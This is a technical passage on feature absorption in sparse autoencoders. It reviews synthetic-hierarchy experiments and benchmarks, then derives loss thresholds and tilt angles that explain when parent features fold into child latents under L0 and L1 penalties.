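Chanin and colleagues show one trained SAE for each setting and do not report how many random seeds they tried. Their hierarchies contain just one parent and one child. Later researchers used larger trees, in which a parent can have several children.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) built a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, plus a root feature that is always present. Every other feature can appear only if its parent does. They trained a standard SAE with 20 latents for 40,000 steps of 200 inputs each, or 8 million inputs. The SAE's parent latents did not fire when their children were present, and its decoder directions for parents and children were highly similar.

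Absorption can therefore affect several parents at once and leave several exceptions in each. Bussmann and colleagues also trained an SAE with a different objective on the same data, and its parent latents kept firing when their children were present. So the activations contained the information needed to separate parents from children, but the standard SAE didn't use it. Bussmann and colleagues don't report results across random seeds either.

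*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that absorption is repeatable. It adapts the same benchmark to a two-level tree with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, trained to fixed sparsity targets, both absorbed parents into children.

They then varied how similar the features within each level were to each other, while keeping parents and children perpendicular. For each setting, they measured how much the similarities between learned directions within a level differed from the true ones, and how much the learned directions mixed features from different levels. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the similarities within levels but mixed parents with children. The reported errors are medians over 10 runs, so one unusual run cannot explain them, but we cannot tell from a median how often absorption failed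 to occur.

Zhang and colleagues also used a synthetic hierarchy, but to study a different question: when a single parent latent replaces several child latents. Their formula predicted the sparsity at which the parent latent gives a lower loss to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings. This test compared the losses of two fixed solutions without training an SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, 12 switched solutions within one active latent of the predicted budget. The other four, all with 16 children, kept a parent latent alongside latents for the child-specific parts. These results support a loss-based account of SAE training but do not replicate absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it.

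### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the largest test with a built-in hierarchy. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees. Each parent has up to four children, at most one of which can be present at a time, and the trees extend three levels below the root. The features also overlap, vary in size and differ widely in frequency, and some have correlations that don't come from the trees. Each input contains 34 features on average.

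The benchmark makes absorption easier by strengthening a child by the same factor when its parent is stronger than usual. This keeps the ratio between them more stable, so a single latent can reproduce both features more accurately than if their strengths varied independently.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million inputs. They matched each latent to its closest true feature and used the F1 score to measure how well the latent's firing predicted that feature's presence. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires). The best SAE scored about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost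 perfectly, but the SAEs missed some of them or fired when they were absent.

This result was stable across the five random seeds run at each sparsity level, with variation too small to see on the plots for most types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed to prevent absorption, scored best. They also scored best in a second test on deeper trees, with two children per parent and up to six levels, where the standard L1 SAE did poorly on every measure.

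These scores are consistent with absorption at scale, but they do not measure it. Absorption would reduce a parent latent's recall specifically when a child was present, whereas these scores average over all latents and inputs. The SAEs also have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so they tend to merge correlated features even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents, but it makes the cause of an error harder to identify.

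*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same 16,384-feature model to check whether three common evaluation scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features. The scores are sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, none of which measures absorption directly.

The benchmark records which features are present in every input, so it could support a direct test. A researcher could train an SAE with at least 16,384 latents and compare each parent latent's recall on inputs with and without one of its children. If recall were lower when the child was present, and that child latent's decoder contained a parent component, this would show that the effect from the four-feature experiment persists at this scale.

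## Checking which co-occurrence patterns trigger absorption

The toy experiments mostly compare the two extremes of independent features and a strict hierarchy. Features in a language model can also be related in other ways. "Sky" often occurs with "blue" but doesn't imply it, and a text about algebra can also be about geometry.

In most of these cases, absorption depends on how often the child feature occurs without its parent. When the child's latent also represents the parent, one fewer latent is active on every input that contains both features, and reconstruction gets worse only on inputs that contain the child alone. If the child never occurs without the parent, there are no such inputs, so reconstruction doesn't get worse.

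| Pattern | Example | Inputs that folding spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | "blue" and "Tuesday" | child without parent (common) |
| Positive correlation | "blue" and "sky" | child without parent (less common) |
| Strict implication | "starts with S" and "short" | none |
| Mutual implication | two features that only occur together | none |
| Children that exhaust the parent | "starts with L", with capital L and lowercase l | none |
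| Children that fire together | "mathematics", with algebra and geometry | both children at once |
| Chain of three levels | "animal", "dog" and "labrador" | none |

The calculations below assume as many latents as features, because having too many or too few latents causes other distortions. Unless stated otherwise, the features are orthogonal unit vectors of fixed size.

### A threshold for the L0 penalty

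The trade-off is easy to calculate with an L0 penalty, because every active latent adds the same amount, λ, to the loss. The threshold is derived here rather than taken from a published paper. The derivation compares only two codes (sets of decoder directions, with a rule for which latents fire), so some third code could have a lower loss than both.

In the separate code, one latent decodes to f_P and the other to f_C. This code reconstructs every input exactly and uses two latents when an input contains both features.

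In the folded code, the parent latent still writes f_P but stays off on joint inputs. The child latent has a unit decoder direction that leans towards the parent by the tilt angle φ:

d_C = cos φ · f_C + sin φ · f_P

This latent has to reconstruct both the joint inputs and the inputs with the child alone. If it fires at the best strength for each, the remaining squared errors are:

- on a joint input: 2 − (cos φ + sin φ)² = 1 − sin 2φ
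- on the child alone: 1 − cos² φ = sin² φ

Compared with the separate code, the folded code lowers the average penalty by λq_PC and raises the average error by q_PC(1 − sin 2φ) + q_C sin² φ. Dividing by q_PC and writing r for q_C/q_PC, folding wins when:

λ > 1 − sin 2φ + r sin² φ

The joint inputs favour a tilt of 45°, and the inputs with the child alone favour 0°. The best compromise satisfies tan 2φ = 2/r. Substituting it gives the threshold:

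λ > 1 + r/2 − √(1 + r²/4)

| Share of the child's occurrences that include the parent | r | Best tilt φ | Folding wins when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.0° | 0.95 |
| 25% | 3 | 16.8° | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | 31.7° | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 41.4° | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.053 | 44.2° | 0.026 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 44.9° | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0 | 45° | 0 |

At λ = 1, activating a latent for one unit-sized feature adds as much to the loss as leaving that feature out of the reconstruction. So if the threshold is near 1, folding lowers the loss only when the penalty is almost strong enough to make the SAE drop features altogether. If both features have size m instead of 1, the thresholds are m² times as large, so weak features fold at a smaller λ than strong ones.

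The child's overall frequency cancels out of r, so a rare word and a common word have the same threshold if the parent is equally likely to be present with each. However, absorption reduces the total loss less for the rare word.

Zhang and colleagues derived their threshold for a different case, in which a parent latent replaces several child latents on the same input. Both thresholds come from comparing losses, and neither shows that training will find the code with the lower loss.

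### Independence and positive correlation

In Chanin and colleagues' control run, the child occurred alone three times as often as with the parent, so r was 3. Even at the best tilt of 16.8°, folding would leave an error of 0.45 on each input with both features and 0.08 on each input with the child alone. A full 45° tilt would lower the total loss only if λ exceeded 1.5.

Merging the child into the parent's latent would be worse still. It would spoil the inputs that contain only the parent, which are 19 times as common as those that contain both, and the threshold would be 0.95. So when two features overlap, the rarer one is more likely to absorb the other.

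When two features are independent, the share in the table's first column is the parent's frequency. A parent present on 90 per cent of inputs has a threshold of only 0.054, even with an unrelated child. However, an SAE with a decoder bias can instead put such a common feature in the bias and use a latent to mark its absence, which fits Dorrell's analysis of one-dimensional data.

Positive correlation lowers the threshold gradually, so folding doesn't suddenly become worthwhile for every penalty at some level of correlation. When the child rarely occurs alone, the threshold is roughly r/2, because a latent tilted by 45° leaves half of the child's squared length unexplained on each input where the child is alone.

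Chanin and colleagues tested a near-hierarchy by training an L1 SAE on data where the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise. Sample inputs gave these activations:

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| f_P | 1.00 | 0 |
| f_P + f_C | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| f_C | 0 | 0.95 |

The parent latent weakened on the joint input but kept firing, so this is partial absorption. If the joint reconstruction is close to exact, the child latent must supply the missing third of the parent direction, which implies a tilt of about 18°. When the child occurs alone, the child latent wrongly adds about 0.3 of the parent direction.

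The best folded code for the same data has a tilt of 44°. The difference is possible because an L1 penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so the SAE can reduce the penalty without switching the parent latent off. The 95 per cent run therefore supports the idea that exceptions limit absorption, but it doesn't test the L0 threshold.

The child's strength when it occurs without the parent also matters. Suppose the child has size w when it occurs alone and size 1 when it occurs with the parent. The error on the child alone becomes w² sin² φ, so r in the formula becomes w²q_C/q_PC. If the parent accompanies the child 80 per cent of the time and w is one half, the threshold falls from 0.12 to 0.03. Dorrell discusses a similar "soft" hierarchy, in which "yellow" activates fully only with "daytime" and weakly otherwise. A latent that fires weakly without its parent can therefore be almost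 as vulnerable to absorption as one that never fires without it.

High correlation alone doesn't rule out separate latents in Dorrell's theory either. Correlated features can remain stable if one still covers its full range of values while the other is off.

### Strict implication

In a strict hierarchy, r is zero, so the best tilt is exactly 45° and folding is optimal at any positive penalty. The L1 version has the same solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a proof from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda on superposition, for two nested features and an idealised SAE that can choose the best activations for every input without an encoder. In this setting, the best dictionary has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum of the parent and child.

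Plascencia then looked for this outcome in trained SAEs and did not find it. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 possible parent-child pairs. Plascencia varied the share of pairs that formed a strict hierarchy from none to all. Across 3,500 training runs with an L1 penalty, no SAE learned a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every pair formed a strict hierarchy.

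More fundamentally, however, none of these SAEs recovered the full set of features. In the 200 runs that followed the original protocol, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. On each input, the SAEs also used about 10 to 28 times the share of latents that the true code would, yet they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long barely changed the result.

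The loss calculation starts from an SAE with a recognisable latent for each feature and checks whether folding would lower the loss. Most of Plascencia's SAEs never reached that starting point, so their failure to merge features is weak evidence about whether a working SAE would. The merge criterion would also have missed mild absorption, because it excluded any direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to either feature. For perpendicular features, that rules out tilts below about 26°, including the 18° tilt from the near-hierarchy.

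The result shows that strict implication doesn't guarantee visible absorption. Plascencia leaves the reason open. It could be the ReLU encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the path of training. Nesting a pair made the child 32 times rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of hierarchy and rarity. Feature strengths also varied between 1 and 2, which makes it harder for one latent to represent two features.

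### Mutual implication

If two features only occur together, both q_P and q_C are zero. A single latent that outputs their sum reconstructs every joint input exactly, so the second latent never has to fire. Folding therefore lowers the sparsity penalty by λq_PC without adding reconstruction error, as it does for strict implication.

The result is a merger rather than absorption. No general latent remains that misleadingly appears to track the parent. A researcher might describe the surviving latent incompletely, but it fires on every input where either feature is present.

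If their strengths are fixed, two such features produce the same activations as one feature pointing along their sum, so no training objective that uses only the activations can distinguish the two cases. If the features varied in strength independently, the inputs would spread over a plane instead of a line, and a single latent could no longer reconstruct them all. A second latent would then improve reconstruction, but the SAE would not necessarily learn one latent for each original feature.

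### Children that exhaust the parent

Some parent features also never occur without a child. For example, every token that starts with the letter L starts with either "l" or "L", so the general feature "starts with L" always occurs with exactly one of these two children.

Suppose the SAE starts with three latents, one for the parent and one for each child. If both child latents absorb the parent, they write f_P + f_A and f_P + f_B, where f_A and f_B are the child features. The parent latent would then never fire, because every input with the parent also has one of the children. Every token that starts with L now needs one latent instead of two, so the average number of active latents on this group of features halves.

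Absorption has become feature splitting. Two latents, each with a clear rule for when it fires, together cover the whole concept, and no general latent with hidden exceptions remains.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the capital and lowercase latents they had found belonged together by using k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier on only the k most useful latents. For the letter L, moving from one latent to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, the second latent made almost no difference. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the score by more than 0.03, and found more splits in sparser SAEs. This is what one would expect if stronger sparsity pressure makes general latents less worthwhile.

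The pair does not prove that the language model has a separate "starts with L" direction. If f_P always occurs with f_A or f_B, the data contains only the sums f_P + f_A and f_P + f_B. A model with two features at an angle of 60° and no parent feature would produce the same activations, and an SAE trained on it would correctly learn the same two latents.

Most parent latents still fire on some inputs that no child latent covers. As an SAE gains latents for more S-words, its "starts with S" latent fires on fewer inputs. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category stands for "not one of the other low-level categories". On this view, the parent latent represents the inputs its child latents don't cover, and it disappears when they cover all of the parent feature's inputs.

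A parent can lose its latent earlier if the SAE needs that latent for another feature. The LessWrong post *Broken Latents* reports a case with 20 features and five latents, in an SAE whose encoder and decoder shared weights. One parent had two children and could also occur alone. The SAE represented all three features with mixtures in two latents and used the remaining latent for a feature it had previously ignored. The shared weights and the shortage of latents both affect this result, so it does not isolate the cause.

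### Children that fire together

In the cases so far, at most one child occurs with the parent at a time. If a text is about both algebra and geometry, two child latents fire. If both have fully absorbed "mathematics", each adds f_P to the reconstruction, which then contains it twice, and the error is 1. The parent latent cannot correct this, because a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it.

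The encoder can reduce the error by weakening both child latents when they fire together. The best strength for each is two thirds, which reconstructs too much of the parent and too little of each child, for a total error of 1/3. The encoder directions that produce this strength are f_A − f_B/3 for the first child and f_B − f_A/3 for the second. When k children occur together, the lowest possible error is (k − 1)²/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for two children, 1 for three and 1.8 for four.

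The SAE can avoid even this error if only one child absorbs the parent. The table compares the number of active latents in the three solutions.

| Input | Separate latents | Only A absorbs | Both absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f_P + f_A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| f_P + f_B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| f_P + f_A + f_B | 3 | 2 | 2, with error 1/3 |

When only A absorbs the parent, every reconstruction is exact and the SAE saves a latent whenever A is present. The first absorption is therefore free, however much the children overlap. The second saves one more latent when B occurs without A, but adds an error whenever both occur. It pays off when:

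λ × (share of inputs with B but not A) > (share of inputs with both) / 3

If each child occurs independently on a fraction p of the parent's inputs, this becomes λ > p/(3(1 − p)). The threshold is 0.018 at p = 0.05, 0.22 at p = 0.4 and 0.33 at p = 0.5. Rare children can therefore almost all absorb the parent, while overlap between common children raises the threshold. As before, these thresholds come from comparing particular codes, and letting the two latents tilt by less than 45° could lower them.

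*Broken Latents* found a related correction in another trained SAE, which had five latents and shared weights between its encoder and decoder. Two children had a common parent that was too weak to get its own latent. Both child latents took on some of the parent direction, and each also gained a negative component of the other child. *Broken Latents* suggests that these negative components offset the extra parent direction when both children are present. The correction has the same sign as the one in the encoder directions above. Because the encoder and decoder shared weights, it had to appear in both.

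Overlapping children can also divide the parent between them. If A and B always occurred together, each latent could carry half of f_P, and the halves would sum to exactly f_P. Chanin and colleagues point out that their measure of absorption in language models would miss such cases because it requires a single dominant absorbing latent. They describe a version that sums the contributions of several latents, but did not use it because it needs another threshold that is hard to set in a principled way.

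The limit on absorption depends on the parent contributing the same amount whether one child is present or several. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, each child adds its own copy of the shared direction, so an input with two children contains that direction twice. Child latents that each write one copy then reconstruct the input exactly. We would need to measure a language model's activations to know which model describes them better. A text about two branches of mathematics might activate "mathematics" more strongly than a text about one, but not necessarily twice as strongly.

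### Chains of three levels

Hierarchies can have more than two levels. For example, every labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal. With f_1, f_2 and f_3 as the features for animal, dog and labrador, an input in this chain can be f_1, f_1 + f_2 or f_1 + f_2 + f_3. If each feature has its own latent, these inputs need one, two and three active latents respectively.

The following SAE reconstructs all three exactly with one active latent each. Its decoder directions are shown before scaling to unit length.

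| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | f_1 − f_2 | f_1 | animals other than dogs |
| Dog | f_2 − f_3 | f_1 + f_2 | dogs other than labradors |
| Labrador | f_3 | f_1 + f_2 + f_3 | labradors |

Folding removes one active latent for each dog that isn't a labrador and two for each labrador. It doesn't worsen the reconstruction of any input, because a lower feature never occurs without the ones above it. With unit-norm decoders, the L1 penalty on a labrador input falls by 1.27, from 3 to √3, compared with 0.59 for an input with two levels. Folding deeper features therefore reduces the penalty more each time they occur, although they usually occur less often.

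The tilt also grows with depth in the hierarchy. The dog latent's decoder direction is 45° from f_2, as in the two-feature case. The labrador latent's is 54.7° from f_3, because it combines three features in equal amounts. A researcher who took 45° as the upper limit for absorption would misread the labrador latent.

Each latent's encoder subtracts only the feature one level below it. The animal latent's encoder has no component along "labrador", because subtracting "dog" already keeps the latent from firing on labradors. The labrador latent's decoder, however, contains every ancestor. In this idealised case, someone could reconstruct the hierarchy from the weights by reading the direct links from the encoders and the full line of descent from the decoders.

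An exception at one level affects every level below it. If "dog" sometimes occurred without "animal", as it might in "hot dog", both the dog and labrador latents could wrongly add the animal direction. Folding "dog" into the labrador latent would still cause no reconstruction error as long as every labrador was a dog. An SAE could then absorb one link of the chain completely and another only partly, or not at all. These are predictions based on which solution has the lowest loss, not results from a trained SAE.

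### Does any co-occurrence cause absorption?

Soon after naming absorption, the researchers who discovered it claimed more broadly that it will happen any time features co-occur. Their examples included dogs being animals, the sky being blue and 3 being a number.

The control run contradicts this claim if absorption means a visible change in the latents. The parent and child features occurred together in about 1.25 million training inputs, and the SAE still represented them separately.

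The three examples also describe different patterns. Dogs are always animals and 3 is always a number, but the sky can be grey or black. If half of all mentions of the sky involved blue, folding would need an L0 penalty of 0.38, more than a third of the level at which the SAE would start to drop features. If 99 per cent did, a penalty of 0.005 would be enough. Folding depends more on how rarely the more specific feature occurs without the other than on how often the two occur together.

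Perfect co-occurrence doesn't always lead to absorption. Two features that always occur together merge, and if a parent feature's children cover all its inputs, the parent splits. When children overlap, each one implies the parent, but the loss may be lowest when only one of them absorbs it.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models on a first-letter task, which is unusually favourable to absorption. Every word has one fixed first letter, so the implication from word to letter has no exceptions, and a token cannot be two words at once, so the child features never overlap. Features for topics, tone or intent are likely to have exceptions and overlaps. Absorption rates from the first-letter task may therefore overstate how strongly those features absorb one another.

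## Telling partial absorption from full absorption

With a strict hierarchy and features of fixed strength, the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present. Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption when they let the child sometimes occur without the parent and, separately, when they varied the parent's strength. In both experiments, the parent latent still fired on inputs that contained both features, but more weakly than it should have.

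### When the parent's strength varies

The first experiment keeps the strict hierarchy, the perpendicular features and the L1 penalty. The only change is that the parent's size now varies around 1, while the other features keep a size of exactly 1. Sample inputs gave these activations:

| Parent's size | Child's size | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
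| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues describe the parent latent's weak activation as a correction, which is needed because the child latent reconstructs the two features in a fixed proportion. The correction is small, so the total L1 penalty is still lower than with a separate latent for each feature.

In the table, when the parent's size falls from 1.00 to 0.90, the parent latent also falls by 0.10, while the child latent stays at 1.27. The child latent therefore supplies a constant amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent supplies the rest. When the parent's size is 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much. The parent latent can only add to the reconstruction, so it switches off, and the excess remains as a small error.

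This also explains why absorption stops at around 0.78. Suppose the child latent supplies an amount t of the parent direction. Raising t lowers the penalty on every input where the parent is stronger than t, because the correction shrinks by more than the child latent grows. But raising t also adds error on every input where the parent is weaker than t. With a weak penalty, the best t is near the lower end of the parent's usual range, so the child latent supplies only the amount of the parent direction that is almost always present.

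The paper gives the variance of the parent's size as 0.1, but an earlier forum post about the same experiment gives the standard deviation as 0.1, which is a variance of 0.01. The recorded activations fit the forum post's figure better. If the sizes follow a normal distribution around 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the parent below 0.78 on about 1.4 per cent of joint inputs. A variance of 0.1 would put it there on about 24 per cent, and so much absorption would then be worth the resulting error only under a fairly strong penalty. Such a penalty would have shrunk the parent latent's activation on the parent alone noticeably below the recorded 1.00.

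### When the child sometimes occurs alone

The second experiment uses the near-hierarchy described earlier. The child occurs alone 5 per cent of the time, and the parent latent fires at 0.67 when the parent and child occur together. All features have a fixed size of 1, so there is no variation in size for the parent latent to correct.

The forum post reports two more runs on the same kind of data. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the parent latent fired at 0.61 on a joint input, and with a coefficient of 0.02, it did not fire at all. The stronger penalty turned partial absorption into full absorption, even though the child occurred alone just as often.

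### One angle reproduces the activations

The tilt angle φ connects these results. Chanin and colleagues report the activations without a formula for them, but one follows from the geometry. As before, the parent latent's decoder direction is f_P, and the child latent's unit decoder direction has components cos φ along f_C and sin φ along f_P. On a joint input, only the child latent can supply f_C, so an exact reconstruction needs z_C cos φ = 1. The child latent then also supplies z_C sin φ = tan φ of the parent direction, and the parent latent has to add the remainder. If shrinkage is small enough to ignore, the activations are:

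- **joint input:** child latent 1/cos φ, parent latent 1 − tan φ
- **child alone:** child latent cos φ, parent latent 0

The last line gives the best reconstruction possible with the child latent alone, which has the squared error of sin² φ calculated earlier.

The table compares these formulas with the three runs in which the child sometimes occurs alone. Each cell gives the calculated value first and the recorded value second.

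| Run | Tilt φ | Child latent, joint input | Parent latent, joint input | Child latent, child alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 18° | 1.05 / 1.05 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Forum post, coefficient 0.005 | 21.3° | 1.07 / 1.07 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Forum post, coefficient 0.02 | 45° | 1.41 / 1.40 | 0 / 0 | 0.71 / 0.70 |

Adjusting only the angle in each row reproduces that row's three recorded activations to within about 0.01. The formulas also predict that the child latent's two activations multiply to 1 at any angle, and the recorded products are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98.

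For a parent of size a, the parent latent's activation on a joint input becomes a − tan φ, or zero if that is negative. Setting tan φ to 0.78 (φ ≈ 38°) gives 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for the three joint inputs in the first experiment, which match the recorded values. The same angle gives child latent activations of 1.27 for the first two inputs and 1.25 for the third, where the recorded value is 1.26.

The forum post's own version of that experiment fits the formulas less well. Its parent latent fired at 0.20, 0.10 and 0, but its child latent fired at 1.37 each time. If both features have size 1, an angle that gives 1.37 for the child latent would give only 0.06 for the parent latent. The formulas require both unit-length decoder directions and exact reconstruction. That SAE probably lacked at least one of these, because its parent latent fired at 1.14 when only the parent feature was present.

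The formulas also explain why the child latent's encoder gained a positive component along the parent feature in the run with the higher coefficient, which the forum post leaves unexplained. At 45°, the child latent should fire at 0.71 on the child alone and at 1.41 when the parent is also present. The parent's presence must therefore add about 0.71 to the latent's pre-activation, which requires a positive parent component in the encoder. A negative bias can then keep the latent from firing on the parent alone. In general, the required increase is sin φ tan φ, which is only 0.10 at 18°, so the effect is much easier to see in the run with more absorption. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs alone, so the encoder does not need this component.

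### When full absorption is not 45°

An angle of 45° means full absorption only when the two features have the same size. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a strict hierarchy in which the parent is always c times as strong as the child on joint inputs. At full absorption, the absorbing latent has the decoder direction (f_C + c f_P)/√(1 + c²), so tan φ = c. If the child has size 1, full absorption lowers the L1 penalty on a joint input by λ[(1 + c) − √(1 + c²)] compared with separate latents.

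| Parent's size relative to the child (c) | Tilt at full absorption | Penalty saved, in units of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.38 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.59 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.76 |

A tilt of 26.6° could therefore mean full absorption of a weak parent or partial absorption of a strong one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know the features' relative sizes or check whether the parent latent fires. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues examined in Gemma Scope has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, yet the main "starts with S" latent does not fire at all on the token "short". The "short" latent fires strongly, which compensates for its small component along that direction.

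In the model used by Suvorikova and colleagues, variation in the sizes of the parent and child features prevents full absorption when it changes their ratio. If the ratio stays the same from one input to the next, one latent can reproduce both features by firing more or less strongly. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent varied while the child did not, so the ratio changed and the parent latent had to correct for the change.

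Suvorikova and colleagues also define an absorbed fraction, which differs from the tilt. It is the share of the parent's total squared activation that falls on inputs where the child is present. In the strict toy hierarchy, the child is present on a fifth of the parent's occurrences, so the fraction is 20 per cent even though absorption on those inputs is complete. A low fraction can therefore mean that absorption affects few inputs, not that it is weak on each one.

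### How the L1 coefficient sets the angle

When the child sometimes occurs alone, the best angle balances a lower penalty on joint inputs against a higher error on inputs with the child alone. For features of size 1, the part of the average loss that depends on φ is:

λq_PC(1 − tan φ + 1/cos φ) + q_C(sin² φ + λ cos φ)

If φ is small and measured in radians, tan φ is close to φ, sin² φ is close to φ², and the remaining changes are negligible when λ is also small. The loss is then approximately a constant plus

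−λq_PC φ + q_C φ²

which, like the earlier calculation of δ with free-norm decoders, gives a minimum at

φ ≈ λq_PC / (2q_C)

The saving grows in proportion to φ, while the error grows in proportion to φ². When φ is close to zero, the saving is larger, so an L1 penalty of any strength produces some tilt, though it may be too small to notice. The angle also depends on the size of the features. If both have size m, the saving is m times as large and the error m² times as large, so φ becomes λq_PC/(2mq_C). Larger features therefore absorb less at the same λ.

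For larger angles, setting the derivative of the full expression to zero gives the penalty at which a particular tilt is best. With r = q_C/q_PC as before:

λ = r sin 2φ / (1/(1 + sin φ) + r sin φ)

In the near-hierarchy, r is 5/95, or about 0.053. A tilt of 18° then requires a λ of about 0.040, 21.3° requires 0.047, and 45° requires 0.084. The penalty would have to less than double to turn the forum post's partial absorption into full absorption. The post quadrupled its coefficient, so if the coefficient is proportional to λ, this calculation also predicts full absorption in the second run.

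The predicted tilts do not match the observed ones in absolute size. If λ equaled the software's coefficient, the two runs should have had tilts of about 2.6° and 9.6°, but the observed tilts were 21.3° and 45°. The paper gives no separate coefficient for its own version. If that run used the main toy experiment's coefficient of 0.00003, the predicted tilt would be less than 0.02°, compared with the observed 18°.

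However, the coefficient need not equal λ. A program that averages the squared error over 50 dimensions, instead of summing it, makes the penalty 50 times as strong relative to the error. Rescaling the activations before training also changes the balance. Notation differs between papers too. Dorrell writes the penalty's weight as 2λ, so his λ is half as large for the same loss. Chanin and colleagues used a coefficient of 2.5 for their SAEs on the language models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. With the loss used here, a λ of 2.5 would prevent any latent for a single feature of size 1 from activating, so their coefficient must be on a different scale.

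Shrinkage gives a rough independent estimate of λ, because a latent for one feature of size 1 should fire at 1 − λ/2. In the forum post's run with the higher coefficient, the parent latent fired at 0.98 on the parent alone, which suggests a λ of about 0.04. At that λ, the formula gives a tilt of about 18°, still well short of 45°. Training might have stopped before reaching the minimum, or the software's loss might differ in some other way. The runs therefore support the claim that a stronger L1 penalty increases absorption, but they do not confirm how much absorption a given penalty should cause.

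### Why L0 tends to be all or nothing

The L1 penalty for a correction of 0.22 is about a fifth of the penalty for an activation of 1, whereas the L0 penalty is the same for both. Under L0, a small tilt therefore adds error whenever the child occurs alone, without reducing the penalty. The best L0 solution for the near-hierarchy is thus either no tilt or nearly full absorption, and it switches from one to the other at the L0 threshold of about 0.026 calculated earlier.

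The table below compares the best solution under each penalty when the child occurs alone 5 per cent of the time. All features have size 1. The L0 columns compare only the separate and folded codes, and the parent activations do not include the effect of shrinkage.

| λ | L1: tilt | L1: parent latent on joint input | L0: tilt | L0: parent latent on joint input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1° | 0.91 | 0° | 1 |
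| 0.02 | 9.6° | 0.83 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.03 | 13.9° | 0.75 | 44.2° | 0 |
| 0.05 | 22.5° | 0.59 | 44.2° | 0 |
| 0.08 | 39.4° | 0.18 | 44.2° | 0 |
| 0.10 | 44.3° | 0 | 44.2° | 0 |

Neither penalty is better at every strength. Below the threshold, the lowest-loss solution under L0 keeps the two latents fully separate, while the one under L1 already mixes them slightly. At strengths between about 0.03 and 0.08, the L0 solution is full absorption, while the L1 solution keeps the parent latent active. Training with an L0 penalty may not reach the lowest-loss solution.

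L0 can still produce a kind of partial absorption when the parent's size varies. Consider a child latent tilted by 45° in a strict hierarchy. If it fires at the best strength on each joint input, the error without a correction from the parent latent is (a − 1)²/2, where a is the parent's size. If a has a standard deviation of 0.1, this error averages only 0.005. At λ = 0.01, a correction lowers the total loss only when a is above about 1.14, which happens on about 8 per cent of joint inputs if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The parent latent would then fire only on the few joint inputs with an unusually strong parent, whereas under L1 it fires weakly on most joint inputs.

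A cap on the number of active latents has a similar effect on weak activations. In a TopK SAE, a correction of 0.12 takes up one of the K places, just as an activation of 1 would, and it is among the first to be dropped when there are too few places. But if places are left over, the loss does not discourage a weak correction. The BatchTopK experiment by Chanin and colleagues used a strict hierarchy and fixed sizes, so it does not show how absorption under a cap responds to exceptions or variation.

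### What a firing latent says about the concept

Many uses of SAEs treat a latent as a detector that fires exactly when its concept is present. Partial absorption undermines this assumption less than full absorption does, but how much less depends on what causes the partial absorption.

| Case | Parent latent when both features have size 1 | Joint inputs on which it is silent | Share of the parent direction it supplies |
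|---|---|---|---|
| Child sometimes alone, 18° | 0.67 | none | about two thirds |
| Parent's size varies, 38° | 0.22 | about 1.4%, for a standard deviation of 0.1 | about a fifth |
| Full absorption, 45° | 0 | all | none |

In the first case, the parent latent fires exactly when the parent feature is present. But its strength alone is ambiguous, because an activation of 0.67 could mean either that the parent feature is weaker than usual or that the child feature is also present.

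When the parent's size varies, the question still has the right answer on almost every joint input. The exceptions are inputs where the parent is weaker than usual, such as three quarters of its normal size, even though it is still clearly present. The result also depends on counting weak activations. Researchers often ignore these to reduce noise, and a cutoff of 0.5 would discard nearly all the corrections, making partial absorption look almost the same as full absorption. A list of the latent's strongest examples would also leave out the joint inputs.

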